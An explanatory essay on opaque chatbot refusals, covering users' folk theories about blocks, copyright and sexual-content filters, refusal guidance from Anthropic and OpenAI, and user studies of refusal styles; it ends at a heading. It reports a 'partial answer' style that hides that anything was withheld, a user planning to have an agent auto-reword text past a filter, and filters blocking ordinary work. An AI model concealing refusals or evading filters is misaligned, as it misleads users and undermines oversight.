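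In *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails*, a short blog post that links to the 404 Media article, Greenhalgh (2025) wrote that it felt as if OpenAI had deliberately launched without guardrails so that it could later use users' anger as an argument against rightsholders. Greenhalgh allowed that it might have been an honest mistake. The timing fits this theory and the lawyers' theory equally well. The notice had already hinted at the rule, so people were now arguing about why OpenAI was enforcing it.

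### Folk theories

Researchers call explanations like these folk theories. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition, taken from earlier work by DeVito and others: "intuitive, informal theories that individuals develop to explain the outcomes" of technological systems. Under this definition, the theories also guide how people behave towards the systems. Someone who believes in a secret list of banned words will hunt for the banned word. A folk theory can also be correct, and the forum member who suggested copyright for "Country Roads" was probably right.

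Much of the research is about social media, where moderators remove people's posts. A removal can feel like a public rebuke of the user's own work, whereas only the user sees a chatbot refuse a request for lyrics. In both cases, the user gets a decision without a usable reason.

Jhaver and colleagues surveyed Reddit users whose posts had been removed only hours earlier. For a week, they sampled recent posts from across the site, waited at least three hours to give volunteer moderators time to act, and then wrote to users whose posts had been removed. About 8% of those contacted submitted the survey, leaving 907 usable responses after cleaning.

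The researchers sorted the 849 written comments by theme, and a comment could count under more than one. Users accepted the removal as appropriate in 18% of the comments, didn't understand why it had happened in 37%, and expressed frustration in 29%. About 42% of the 907 hadn't known that their post was gone until the invitation arrived.

When posts were removed without notice, people in the survey came up with their own explanations, and often blamed a hostile moderator. Many whose political posts had vanished concluded that the moderators were politically biased. One of them wrote of being "punished for disagreeing with the mods' personal opinions". The researchers didn't check whether the removals followed the rules, so the survey can't show how many of these explanations were wrong.

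Earlier studies of larger platforms found much the same. West (2018), in *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned*, surveyed 519 people who had experienced moderation about their folk theories, feelings towards the platforms and attempts to reverse decisions. Suzor, West and colleagues (2019), in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About Transparency?*, read 380 reports users sent to a campaign website between 2015 and 2017. Only half of these users felt confident they understood what the platform had done, and 108 weren't sure which content had caused it. More than half (214) gave their own explanation of the platform's motives. As the researchers acknowledge, people who write to a website about online censorship are likely to be angrier than average, so these proportions don't describe users in general.

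Users also share folk theories. Savolainen (2022), in *The shadow banning controversy*, uses the term "algorithmic folklore" for beliefs about moderation that people pass on informally and that may conflict with the official account. Her example is shadowbanning, in which a platform supposedly hides someone's posts without telling them. The University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning* describes how some users test one another's accounts to check for it. The forum members who timed ChatGPT's output did something similar with fewer accounts.

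### The Chicago study of AI tools

The closest evidence on AI products comes from a University of Chicago study, *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first read the published rules of 14 tools that generate text or images, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney. Nearly all prohibit both copyright violations and sexual material. The researchers found no difference in how the policies treat the two. In both cases, the tool blocks the request or removes the result, and may show a warning. The exception was certain illegal material, such as images of child abuse, which companies may report to the authorities.

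Social networks tend to take down copyright violations at once but investigate hate speech before acting, so a user can sometimes work out which rule applied from what the platform does. Users of the AI tools in the study can't infer the rule from how the tool handles their request.

For the second half of the study, the researchers collected 1,123 Reddit posts about moderation in six of the tools and more than 33,000 comments, then analysed a random sample of 130 posts and their 3,839 comments. Users of five of the six tools complained about unclear explanations, often just a notice that they had violated a policy or a line such as "I can't assist with that request".

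The theories in these threads were more varied than those in the social media surveys. Some users thought the blocks were random, because an image generator produces something different each time and may include forbidden material that nobody requested. Others thought the filter used a list of banned words. A ChatGPT user suspected that the system kept a record of troublemakers, since it kept refusing friends who "constantly try to break it" but allowed 95% of the user's own attempts. Another found that prompts couldn't include the names Elon Musk or Joe Rogan, although other famous names were allowed, and blamed the developers' personal bias.

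At least the first of these is partly right, since image generators do vary their output. Randomness might also explain why one user could marry Nightwing to Starfire but not Batman to Catwoman, although the same comics publisher owns all four characters. The study covers people who chose to post on Reddit about creative work, much of it with images, and ChatGPT dominates the discussions. The study doesn't measure how many users held each theory or how often they blamed the wrong rule.

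### What steers the guess

People tend to blame whatever is most striking about their request. In *Claude's Filters Are a Bit Over The Top*, a content filter blocked a student who was using Claude Code to copy text from screenshots of a computer security textbook into a study guide. The student found this understandable because security terms look suspicious out of context. Copying a published textbook word for word more likely triggered the filter, though this is also an inference. A history student copying a chapter on the Corn Laws might have hit the same block and would have had to explain it some other way.

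A ChatGPT user in the Chicago study reasoned in the same way when the image generator apparently refused a portrait request containing the word "headshot". The user assumed that the filter had taken the word to mean a shot to the head. That may well be right, but the user guessed it by looking for the most alarming word in the request.

Users who guess the reason for a refusal from a song's words can easily miss copyright, because the words don't show who owns them. When a product refuses to provide the lyrics to "WAP", users are likely to blame the explicit language without thinking of the song's owners.

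The wording of a notice also makes people more likely to assume a moral reason, especially if it mentions a "violation". In the title of a post, freedomben wrote that Claude "claims the AGPLv3 license violates" its content policy. That claim wasn't in the notice, which was a report that a filter had blocked some output. freedomben drew the conclusion about the licence.

Suno, the music generator that lost to GEMA in Munich, lists copyright and content limits together in its published rules. Suno says a song may fail to generate if it names a famous musician or other celebrity, uses a copyrighted or trademarked term, insults or defames someone, or contains "excessive profanity" or "other inappropriate topics or phrases". The word "other" implies that trademarked terms are inappropriate in the same way as insults.

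A songwriter whose verse swears three times and mentions Beyoncé could suspect at least two of the reasons on that list. They would naturally remove the swearing first, especially as Suno doesn't define "excessive", but if Beyoncé's name caused the block, the second attempt would fail as well. Suno invites people who are unsure why it flagged something to contact its team, which is more than many companies offer, but this is a slow way to find out whether one word caused the block.

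Users also rely on earlier grievances to decide whom to blame. The Cursor user blamed Cursor, having already thought that it released updates without testing them. freedomben wrote that it wouldn't be the first time Anthropic had pulled the rug from under its users. Suzor and colleagues quote two Facebook users with nearly opposite theories. A conservative thought the company had hired too many young people steeped in identity politics, while a feminist suspected one or more male moderators who were hostile to women and minorities. Both imagined a familiar opponent without having any information about who had made the decision.

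A grievance may be justified, however. During the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, many Arab users believed that Facebook was suppressing posts that supported the Palestinians. In *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) collected 448 deleted Arabic posts, most of them about the conflict, and had ten Arab annotators judge each one against Facebook's rules. In about 60% of the judgements, the annotator found that the post broke no rules. The annotators may have shared the researchers' sympathies, and users had chosen which deleted posts to submit, so this isn't proof of bias. But Human Rights Watch also accused Facebook's owner, Meta, of censoring such posts, and it would be wrong to treat the users' suspicion as just a misunderstanding.

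### A worked example

The cost of blaming the wrong limit depends on how often each one is responsible. Companies don't publish those rates for lyrics, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose that a product's reproduction limit stops 90% of requests for the lyrics of a famous explicit song, and its sexual-content limit stops 20%. Suppose also that the two filters are independent, meaning that a block by one makes a block by the other neither more nor less likely. Out of 1,000 requests, the filters would then stop 920:

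| What stops the request | Calculation | Requests | Share of blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction limit alone | 0.9 × 0.8 | 720 | 78% |
| Both limits | 0.9 × 0.2 | 180 | 20% |
| Sexual-content limit alone | 0.1 × 0.2 | 20 | 2% |
| Neither | 0.1 × 0.8 | 80 | – |

A user who blames the sexual content might ask for a version without the explicit words. If this satisfies the sexual-content limit but makes no difference to the reproduction limit, it would help only the 20 people whom the sexual-content limit alone had stopped, or about one blocked user in fifty. The reproduction limit would still block the 180 who had run into both. They would get the same message again and might reasonably conclude that they hadn't cleaned the song up enough.

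Real filters may well not be independent. For instance, both may act only once the model starts writing out the lyrics, so neither is triggered if the model declines at the outset. Even so, if the copyright filter still stops 90% of requests and the sexual-content filter 20%, the sexual-content filter can be the sole cause of at most 10% of the blocks, and only when the two overlap as little as possible. Removing the sexual wording from a blocked request would therefore fail at least 90% of the time.

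The rates themselves matter much more. In a product where the reproduction limit stopped 20% of requests and the sexual-content limit stopped 90%, 78% of blocked users would get through if they removed the sexual content. Rewriting would be well worth trying there but nearly useless in the first product, and users of both would see the same generic message.

When a reworded request succeeds by luck, the user can wrongly conclude that the original wording caused the refusal. Suppose that in the first product, each attempt at the original request has an 8% chance of returning the lyrics, and each attempt at a cleaned-up version has a 10% chance. Out of every ten people who succeed with a clean version, eight would have succeeded by repeating the original request, but all ten have reason to tell a forum that the explicit language was the problem.

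### What wrong guesses cost

The most immediate effect is wasted work. A ChatGPT user in the Chicago study described redoing a message ten times to find the words that had triggered the filter, which used up much of a limited message allowance. If the refusal was due to copyright, there may be no specific words that triggered it.

Rewording can do damage. After a forum member suggested trying a different angle, the Cursor user thought of programming the agent to reword its text automatically whenever the filter stopped it. That might get a file past the filter, but a reworded licence is no longer the standard licence, so other programmers couldn't rely on it. The GPL and AGPL both allow anyone to copy their text exactly but forbid changing it, so a filter that blocks exact copies would encourage users to make changes the licence prohibits.

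Some people stop asking. A former user of ChatGPT's image generator wrote on Reddit that after getting "too many warnings for nothing", they would think of things to try but not try them for fear of more warnings. Another worried that a hidden counter added up violations until the account was banned. Lan Gao, who led the study, said in an article published by the University of Chicago that opaque moderation had hampered users' creativity and "sense of agency".

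A refused request for lyrics could easily lead users to censor their own writing needlessly. A songwriter who can't get the lyrics to "WAP" from a chatbot may conclude that it won't help with sexual content, and tone down her own song before asking for help with it. If the chatbot refused because of copyright, she didn't need to change her song, since a limit on reproducing existing lyrics shouldn't block original ones.

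A refusal can also feel like an accusation. The Cursor user said in their first post, "I'm not doing anything sketchy". The security student stressed that they had bought the textbook and had no malicious intent. Neither notice named a specific violation, which may be why both users defended themselves so broadly. Someone who asks for an explicit song and reads that the request violates a policy has more reason to be embarrassed, even if the only reason for the refusal was that a music publisher owns the lyrics.

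Belief in bias also hurts the companies. The suspicion about AGPL code led freedomben to start moving work to Codex, OpenAI's rival product, although Anthropic probably isn't hostile to free software. In 2021 pro-Palestinian activists organised one-star reviews of Facebook's app, and Magdy and colleagues report that its rating in Google's store fell from 4.0 to 2.3 in less than a month.

Such beliefs can also become hard to correct. According to Jhaver and colleagues, DeVito's research found that most folk theories about social media feeds are flexible, so many people would presumably drop a wrong one if they had a better explanation. But one user in the campaign website's reports, suspended from Twitter after discussing the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, welcomed the suspension and wrote that it "validates the work I'm doing".

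## The main views on what a refusal should say

Naming the rule in the refusal could prevent many of these wrong guesses, but people disagree about whether companies should do it. Campaigners for users' rights generally want the rule named. Anthropic asks Claude to be open about declining but doesn't always require an explanation. A compromise is to decide by category, so that a chatbot would readily mention copyright but say little about how it detects requests for weapons. OpenAI's published sample replies have moved from bare refusals towards explanations, though not for song lyrics.

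### Naming the rule

The fullest case for naming the rule comes from disputes over social media. In 2018 a group of civil liberties organisations and academics published the Santa Clara Principles, a voluntary standard for platforms that remove posts or suspend accounts. Suzor and West, who have both studied users' theories about moderation, helped write them. Under the principles, a platform should tell the user which content it acted against, which rule the content broke, how it found the content and how to appeal.

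Users can act on each of these details. If they know the rule, they can check whether it applies to their request. The customer who used Google's model to copy text from its own documents could tell from the code RECITATION that the filter had blocked the output for copying. With a generic message, the customer might have searched the documents for an offensive word. If Claude's notice had given copying as the reason, freedomben would have had less reason to suspect that Anthropic disliked the AGPL. An appeal also gives the company a chance to fix the filter, which it can't do if every user finds a workaround without reporting the problem.

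The reason given for a refusal also affects where a user looks next. A user who learns that a chatbot withheld the words to "WAP" because of copyright can go to a licensed lyrics site or a streaming app that displays lyrics. But if the user thinks the explicit language was the reason, they may try a chatbot with looser rules on sexual content, which could have the same limit on copying.

Naming copyright as the reason would also reassure people who feel accused of asking for pornography. This argument holds even if the user never gets the lyrics or wants to appeal, because people have an interest in not being misjudged, even by a machine. It also applies when sexual content was the reason. The refusal can then describe the product's limits ("I don't write explicit sexual material") rather than the user's conduct ("your request violates our policy").

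Giving reasons might also improve the companies' own decisions. To name the rule behind a refusal, a company must first record which one its software applied, and Azure customers have received blocks where the field for the rule was empty. Named reasons also make mistakes easier to count. If a chatbot told a thousand people that it couldn't provide "Auld Lang Syne" because of copyright, some would know that the song isn't under copyright.

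OpenAI argues in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that public clarity about how models behave is a matter of fairness, because people need to "understand how and why AI is treating them" as it does. It adds that published rules help people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature".

These are arguments for publishing the rules, not for explaining every refusal. In the Model Spec, OpenAI promises transparency about the important rules and reasons behind its models' behaviour, mainly through the document itself. But a user who looked there after being refused the lyrics to "WAP" would find one rule about lyrics and another about erotica. They would have no way to tell which had applied, so the published rules would be much less useful to them than to someone who knew which one to read.

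### The EU's duty to give reasons

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict material they consider illegal or contrary to their terms. This applies when they remove or hide content, stop payments, or suspend a service or an account. The statement must set out the facts behind the decision, any use of automated tools, the law or contract term the service relied on, and the ways to challenge the decision.

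Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires hosting services to give reasons when they restrict what a user provided, probably doesn't cover an ordinary chatbot refusal. The Act defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at that user's request. If ChatGPT declines to write out the lyrics to "WAP", the missing text would have come from the model. A user who pastes in the lyrics for translation has a better argument, since the user supplied the words and the service may store the conversation. Even then, declining to translate the lyrics is different from removing the text the user supplied.

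The duty to give reasons is more likely to apply to takedowns and account suspensions than to refusals. In an app such as Sora, where users publish videos to a feed, the company would probably have to explain to a European user why it took a video down, but not why it refused to make Dracula in Paris. Account suspensions are harder to classify. Anthropic warns that it may close accounts over repeated attempts to extract copyrighted text, and a suspension based on what someone typed fits the wording of Article 17 if the chatbot counts as a hosting service. A user could then have a right to reasons for losing the account, but not for the refusals that led to it.

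### Declining without a reason

Anthropic published a constitution in January 2026 that explains how it wants Claude to behave and why. Claude should be open about declining all or part of a task, but it doesn't always need to give its reasons. It also shouldn't give a deliberately worse answer while pretending to do its best, which Anthropic considers a form of dishonesty. If a user asks for the lyrics to "WAP", Claude therefore shouldn't present a cleaned-up version as the real lyrics.

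Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it does without telling it why. Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't give the reason, so that they can look elsewhere. This gives users some of what the Santa Clara Principles are meant to secure, because they know that Claude has refused rather than malfunctioned, and they can stop trying. But without the reason, they don't know whether the problem was copyright or sexual content, so they can't tell whether to try a lyrics site or a chatbot that allows adult content.

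Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to withhold its reasons for a refusal but doesn't require it to, so Claude may explain that a song is under copyright if that seems useful. The constitution covers only what Claude writes, not the separate notice "Output blocked by content filtering policy". That notice happens to meet the same standard, since it openly reports a block and gives no specific reason.

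Supporters of bare refusals argue that an explanation can show someone who means harm what to change in their request. Without one, that person has to work out what triggered the refusal. Leaving out the reason also causes honest users some confusion, which supporters think is acceptable when the material is dangerous enough.

Explanations can also turn into lectures, which a bare refusal at least avoids. In the February 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to "refuse neutrally and succinctly", usually in one sentence. One of its examples of a bad reply began "I can't in good conscience condone racism" and went on to recommend kindness. In another example, the user requested a graphic sex scene. OpenAI thought the reply "Sorry, I won't engage with content like that" might sound judgmental and preferred "Sorry, I can't do that." A user who asked for "WAP" could easily have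 received the disapproving version.

The preferred sentence also has a weakness, because "can't" makes a rule sound like an inability. ChatGPT can write a sex scene, but a user who takes "can't" literally may conclude otherwise.

The legal argument matters more for lyrics than for most other requests. "These lyrics are copyrighted" is a claim about somebody's property that a chatbot might make without checking. It would be false for "Auld Lang Syne", and even where it is true, as with "WAP", a music publisher could quote it as evidence that the company knew the song was protected. Anthropic has some reason to worry about this, since Judge Lee treated its guardrails as a sign that it knew what its users were generating.

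But if the guardrails already suggest that Anthropic knew, a sentence in the refusal adds little. A company can also choose safer wording, such as "I don't reproduce song lyrics at length", which identifies the limit without saying who owns any particular song. The risk of a lawsuit is therefore a better reason to avoid careless wording than to avoid telling users which limit they have hit.

The best argument for refusing without explanation is that a chatbot can't give a false reason if it gives none. A songwriter who gets no explanation may wrongly guess that sexual content was the problem. But if the chatbot mistakenly tells her so, she has less cause to doubt it and may tone down her song.

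### Deciding by category

A company can have different policies for different refusals. It could weigh how much a reason would help an honest user against how much it would help someone trying to get around the limit, and how much harm that person could do. The policy for requests about songs would therefore differ from the policy for requests about pathogens, where the possible harm is much greater.

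Telling a user that a refusal is about copyright reveals almost nothing. Most people could guess that a recent hit is under copyright, and Microsoft already publishes its 11-word limit for lyrics. Someone who gets past the filter obtains lyrics that many websites display. When the request is for a dangerous procedure, however, a precise account of what triggered the filter could reveal which step matters most. OpenAI writes in the Model Spec that detailed policies against revealing dangerous information "can themselves contain these information hazards".

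This is mainly an argument for withholding details. A would-be bomber learns nothing from a chatbot saying it won't help with explosives, but could learn much more from the phrase that triggered the block or a score that changes with each attempt. So the sensible policy for many dangerous requests may be to name the topic and keep the specifics private.

Sexual content is too broad a category for one disclosure policy. Telling an adult that a lyric was too explicit does no obvious harm. Reporting Azure's severity level after every attempt would let the user keep editing until the text passed, but with "WAP" the result would only be a slightly more explicit song. The same feedback about sexual material involving children would be far more dangerous.

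The copyright category may also need to be divided. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, thought the examples under the first edition's rule on creators' rights, the lyrics of a song and the text of a paywalled article, were "importantly distinct". He also wrote, about two other rules, that one needed to be "far more robust to workarounds". The same intuition underlies treating categories differently.

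Even the strongest statements of the user's right to a reason make some exceptions. The 2021 edition of the Santa Clara Principles lets platforms skip notice for cases such as spam, phishing and malware, if their rules set out these exceptions. Article 17 doesn't apply to deceptive commercial content sent in bulk. In these cases, most notices would go to people deliberately abusing the service.

However, selective silence would make false positives more alarming than they are now. If a chatbot names the rule for copyright, profanity and ordinary erotica but is vague about everything worse, users will learn that a vague message means something serious. A pop fan who asked for a lyric and got the vague message might reasonably wonder what the company suspected them of.

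### OpenAI's sample replies

OpenAI's Model Spec contains sample replies for many kinds of request, so readers can follow the company's thinking across editions. The first edition, from May 2024, left out the reason for refusing. In *Introducing the Model Spec*, the ideal reply to someone asking for tips on getting away with shoplifting is "I can't help with that."

By February 2025, OpenAI's sample refusals covered requests for a song's lyrics and for a steamy story about two people on a train. OpenAI listed the same acceptable reply for both, "Sorry, I can't help with that." A user who received it after asking for the lyrics to "WAP" couldn't have told whether the copyright rule or the sexual-content rule had caused the refusal. OpenAI explained that it had kept the sample refusals fairly uniform for readability and expected real ones to vary, so the replies may have matched only because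 it made drafting easier. OpenAI kept the one-line reply to the train story in its April edition.

The edition of 27 October 2025 is quite different:

| Request | February 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lyrics of a named song | "Sorry, I can't help with that." | "Sorry, I can't provide the full lyrics", with an offer to analyse the themes |
| Steamy story about sex on a train | "Sorry, I can't help with that", or a non-explicit story | "I can't create sexually explicit content", followed by a non-explicit story |
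| Graphic sex scene with a plumber | "Sorry, I can't do that." | "Sorry, I can't write explicit sexual content", with an offer of a milder scene |
| Racist jokes | "Sorry, I can't help with that." | "I can't help with racist jokes", with a short reason and other jokes |
| Explosives needed for a bomb | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | "Sorry, I can't help with calculating quantities for explosives." |

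Under the new guideline behind these changes, the model should typically explain briefly why it can't give a full answer, then help as far as it safely can. OpenAI calls this a "safe completion" and says it has been the preferred approach for its models in most cases since GPT-5. Replies should still never be preachy, and a plain refusal remains acceptable when someone makes a harmful purpose clear. For a request about growing more of a dangerous pathogen, the sample reply is still "Sorry, I can't help with that."

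The lyrics reply follows only half of the guideline, because it offers something useful but doesn't explain why the full text is off limits. The same thing happens with an invented children's book, *The Tale of the Four Clever Bunnies*. A library has told the model that it may output any book in full, but when a reader asks for this one, the model declines and offers a summary, a list of characters or an analysis of themes. It doesn't mention copyright either, although the library's instruction gives the reader good reason to expect the full text.

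The word "full" in a refusal to provide lyrics suggests that the amount of text is the problem. That may be enough explanation for someone who asked for "Hey Jude", but a user who asked for "WAP" could just as easily think the chatbot would supply a censored version.

OpenAI doesn't explain why it names sexual content but not copyright as a reason for refusing. It may have been legally cautious, since GEMA was then suing it over lyrics, or the drafters may have thought the reason was obvious. The document isn't entirely consistent about naming sexual content, either. A request for a sexual story about a high-school student and a teacher appears twice, and one sample reply names the prohibited category while the other only apologizes. If disclosure is supposed to depend on risk, it is odd that the model names explosives but not copyright.

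Elsewhere in the same edition, OpenAI does require a reason when local law forces the model to omit something the Model Spec would otherwise allow. In each affected reply, the model must state what type of information is missing and why it was left out. This requirement wouldn't cover the lyrics to "WAP", because the Model Spec's own rule on creators' rights already forbids them.

A refusal that doesn't mention copyright could also leave users unaware of how much help ChatGPT is meant to give with original songs. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a rap about cats with a swear word in every line, and refusing counts as a violation.

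These samples show the responses OpenAI intends, but users don't always receive them. OpenAI notes that the Model Spec covers the model and not the whole product, so a separate filter's notice can be as uninformative as before. Training can also lag behind a new edition of the Spec. According to OpenAI's October text, models older than GPT-5 typically still give a short, neutral refusal such as "Sorry, I can't help with that".

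OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added another possible reason for a refusal by announcing principles for users aged 13 to 17. If a product mistook an adult for a teenager and refused to write an explicit song, a refusal that cited only copyright or sexual content would not explain the mistake. The user would need to know about the age setting to correct it.

### Three answers to a request for "WAP"

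Suppose a user asks for the full lyrics of "WAP". The invented messages below show roughly what each approach would produce, depending on what stopped the answer.

| What stopped the answer | Name the rule | Decline without a reason | Decide by category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction limit | "I can't reproduce these lyrics because of our copyright rule. A licensed lyrics site may have them. You can report a mistake here." | "I can't provide these lyrics, but I can discuss the song." | "I can't reproduce these lyrics because of our copyright rule." |
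| Sexual-content limit | "The opening verse went over our limit on explicit text. You can ask for a review here." | The same | "These lyrics are more explicit than I can provide." |
| Both limits | "Our rules on copyright and explicit text both stopped this answer. A cleaner version wouldn't solve the copyright problem." | The same | "Our rules on copyright and explicit text both stopped this answer." |
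| Unknown | "A filter stopped this answer, but I can't tell which rule it applied." | The same | "A filter stopped this answer, but I can't tell which rule it applied." |

Always naming the rule and deciding what to disclose by category lead to nearly the same messages here, since neither copyright nor consensual adult sex is dangerous to mention. The two approaches differ in how much detail they give. A notice in the spirit of the Santa Clara Principles would identify the verse that triggered the refusal and offer an appeal. Someone more worried about evasion would name only the category, at least for sexual content.

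A bare refusal is the same in every case, so it is easy to write and impossible to get wrong. But a user stopped by both limits could waste time removing the sexual content from a request that copyright would still block. OpenAI's October 2025 reply to lyrics requests is also a bare refusal, despite its friendlier tone.

If the reproduction filter stopped a song after a few words, the sexual-content filter may never have processed the explicit part. Adding "sexual content wasn't the reason" to the copyright message would reassure an embarrassed user, but the company would be promising something it hadn't checked. A user with a licence for the lyrics could try again and be refused for sexual content.

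### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as whether a company owes people an explanation, and experiments can't settle that. Much of the rest depends on three factual questions.

The first question is whether a stated reason helps the user. If most users ignore reasons or can't act on them, the main argument for naming the rule is fairness.

The choice also depends on whether giving reasons for a refusal helps people get around the limit. If it makes little difference, refusing without explanation loses one of its main justifications, and a company that decides by category whether to give reasons has fewer categories where it needs to withhold them.

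A system may not be able to state the true reason for a refusal. If it can't identify which limit blocked a request involving the song "WAP", it would have to say so or guess, and users would be more likely to believe its guess than their own.

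## Whether a stated reason helps the person refused

A stated reason might help a refused user like the refusal better, feel that they understand it, or actually know which rule stopped the request. It can do some of these without the others. Suppose a copyright filter blocks the lyrics to "WAP" and the app wrongly gives explicit language as the reason. The user might find this reasonable and feel well informed, then waste an hour asking for cleaner versions.

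Most of the experiments below measure whether people like a refusal, and one also measures how open it seemed to them. None tests whether people can identify the rule that caused the refusal, which they need to know to choose their next step.

### What people prefer to a flat refusal

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) reports two early studies of refusal styles, one on refusals due to a model's technical limits and one on refusals due to policy. Both compared a brief refusal that gave no reason with three other styles, called factual, diverting and opinionated. Participants found the brief refusal more frustrating, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style. A review of such user studies in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) likewise concludes that people tend to prefer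 refusals with explanations and alternatives.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, put numbers on these preferences. They recruited 480 people in the United States and gave each of them eight exchanges with chatbots, which produced 3,840 sets of ratings. Before each exchange, the participant read a question and a motive to imagine having, which was harmless in half the exchanges and malicious in the other half. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance, in five styles:

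- A flat refusal, such as "I can't answer that."
- A refusal with a reason.
- A redirection, which declines the request but offers related information.
- A partial answer, which gives general information but is deliberately vague or incomplete, and doesn't mention that anything is missing.
- A full answer.

The table shows how much each of the first four styles changed the average rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with a full answer.

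| Reply | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Transparency | Willingness to use the chatbot again | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −3.45 | −3.68 | −2.63 | −2.98 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | −3.08 | −1.10 | −2.19 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −2.79 | −1.77 | −2.25 | +2.27 |
| Partial answer | −1.41 | −1.42 | −0.94 | −1.21 | +1.11 |

Adding a reason recovered about 58% of the transparency that a flat refusal lost, but only 22% of the satisfaction. People thought the chatbot was being much more open with them but were still unhappy not to get what they had asked for.

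The motive participants imagined made almost no difference to their ratings. They preferred a full answer even when playing someone malicious, so a company can't base its rules on user preferences alone. Satisfaction depended much more on whether the reply matched participants' expectations, although they rated both at the same time, so a general feeling about the reply could have influenced both ratings. If expectations do matter this much, a user who already knows that chatbots don't recite songs may mind the refusal less.

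Zheng and colleagues left copyright out of the study because they wanted requests that could be either innocent or harmful, and they thought copyright violations were usually clear-cut. But one of their questions was a request for powerful lyrics from hip hop songs. They classified it as offensive language, and the malicious motive they gave for it was to start arguments on social media. A user who thinks a request for the lyrics to "WAP" was refused because of the song's language, and overlooks copyright, is classifying the request in much the same way.

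### A summary in place of the song

In this experiment, a partial answer did less than half as much damage as a flat refusal on every measure in the table. For "WAP", a partial answer might be a few paragraphs on the song's themes, its performers and the controversy it caused, without the lyrics. Based on these figures, a company that can give only a reason or a summary should give the summary.

However, the partial answers did well partly because they hid the refusal. Zheng and colleagues describe the style as creating an illusion of compliance. Participants rated it at least as transparent as a refusal with a stated reason, although it was the only one of the four styles that concealed that the chatbot was holding something back. Because people can't object to an omission they haven't noticed, the transparency rating measures how informed they felt, which may be quite different from how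 informed they were.

A company that wants to be honest about refusing can't copy this style exactly, and Anthropic's constitution rules it out for Claude. OpenAI's sample reply to a lyrics request openly declines, then offers to analyse the themes. That is a redirection, and redirections scored about the same for satisfaction as refusals with a reason. The large advantage of partial answers may not carry over when the model gives a summary and admits it is declining the full request.

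Lyrics are also harder to replace than most of the material in the experiment. Participants asked questions such as how vaccines work or why a balanced diet is good for you, which a general answer can largely satisfy. Someone who wants to sing "WAP" at karaoke needs the exact words, so a summary of its themes wouldn't help. But a student writing about sex in pop music might be happy with a good summary and a link to a licensed lyrics site.

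The user may also try to guess the cause from a summary, but this is unreliable. If the chatbot openly explains what "WAP" is about, the user may work out that sex isn't a forbidden topic and suspect copyright. If the summary offers little beyond phrases such as "female empowerment", the user may conclude that the explicit language was the problem. Either conclusion could be wrong, because a product may allow frank discussion of sex and still block explicit lyrics.

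A chatbot refusing to reproduce lyrics could give both a reason and a summary, such as "I can't reproduce these lyrics because of our copyright rule, but here is what the song is about", followed by the summary. Zheng and colleagues tested the styles separately, so their results don't show how people would rate the combination. It would at least avoid the main weakness of each style, because a bare reason gives users nothing to use and an unexplained summary leaves them guessing why they didn't get the lyrics.

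Developers may have to train models specifically to give partial answers. When Zheng and colleagues tested nine language models on similar requests, partial answers were rarer than other kinds of refusal. They also tested six systems of the kind developers use to score replies during training, and these often ranked the partial answer last.

### When the refusals keep coming

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested whether explanations still help when a chatbot refuses often. In February 2026, they recruited 599 people in the United States and showed each person 18 exchanges with an AI system. The exchanges involved general questions about subjects such as health, law and physics. Some answers were correct, and an equal number were hallucinations, meaning they were plausible but false.

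The researchers divided the participants into five groups of about 120. One group saw no refusals. Two groups saw two refusals among the 18 exchanges, with reasons in one group and without them in the other. The last two groups saw four refusals, again with reasons in only one group. After each exchange, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

Among people who saw two refusals, giving a reason raised average satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. Among those who saw four, the average rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could easily have been chance. Even 1.91 is well below the middle of the scale.

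The participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. This makes satisfaction harder to use as a guide, because a chatbot that made up plausible verses for "WAP" might please more people than one that honestly explained its copyright rule.

Participants in the experiment read either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. Neither reason involved copyright or sexual content. Both describe limits on what the system knows, whereas a copyright refusal implies that the system could provide the text but won't. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a copyright refusal would annoy people more, because someone has decided to withhold the song, or less, because it doesn't make the product look incompetent.

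The reasons were also made up. The researchers assigned them to questions in rotation, and other participants saw correct answers to the same questions. Even so, the reasons raised satisfaction, at least when refusals were rare. A company that adds explanations to its refusals could therefore see the same improvement in its user surveys whether the explanations are true or false.

Explanations had no detectable effect on trust in the study by Nahar and colleagues. After 18 exchanges, participants rated the system on 13 items, including whether it was trustworthy, reliable and likable, and whether they would use it again. The researchers averaged these ratings into one score because people tended to answer all the items alike. The score didn't differ reliably between groups, whether or not they had seen refusals or reasons. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, a reason did make people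 more willing to use the chatbot again, but those participants answered right after each reply, while the refusal was fresh, rather than once at the end.

Participants who strongly disliked uncertainty minded refusals more than others did. They rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the average for the four that did. Explanations didn't close this gap. On a more exploratory question about AI refusals in general, people who had seen explanations were somewhat less negative.

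The effect of frequency matters for lyrics because a user who keeps rewording a request for "WAP" will soon be refused more than four times. By the fifth refusal, a line about copyright may be as irritating as no reason. But a clear reason after the first refusal could prevent the next four by telling the user that a cleaner version won't help. The experiment couldn't show this benefit because participants couldn't reword their questions.

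### Reasons that blame the user

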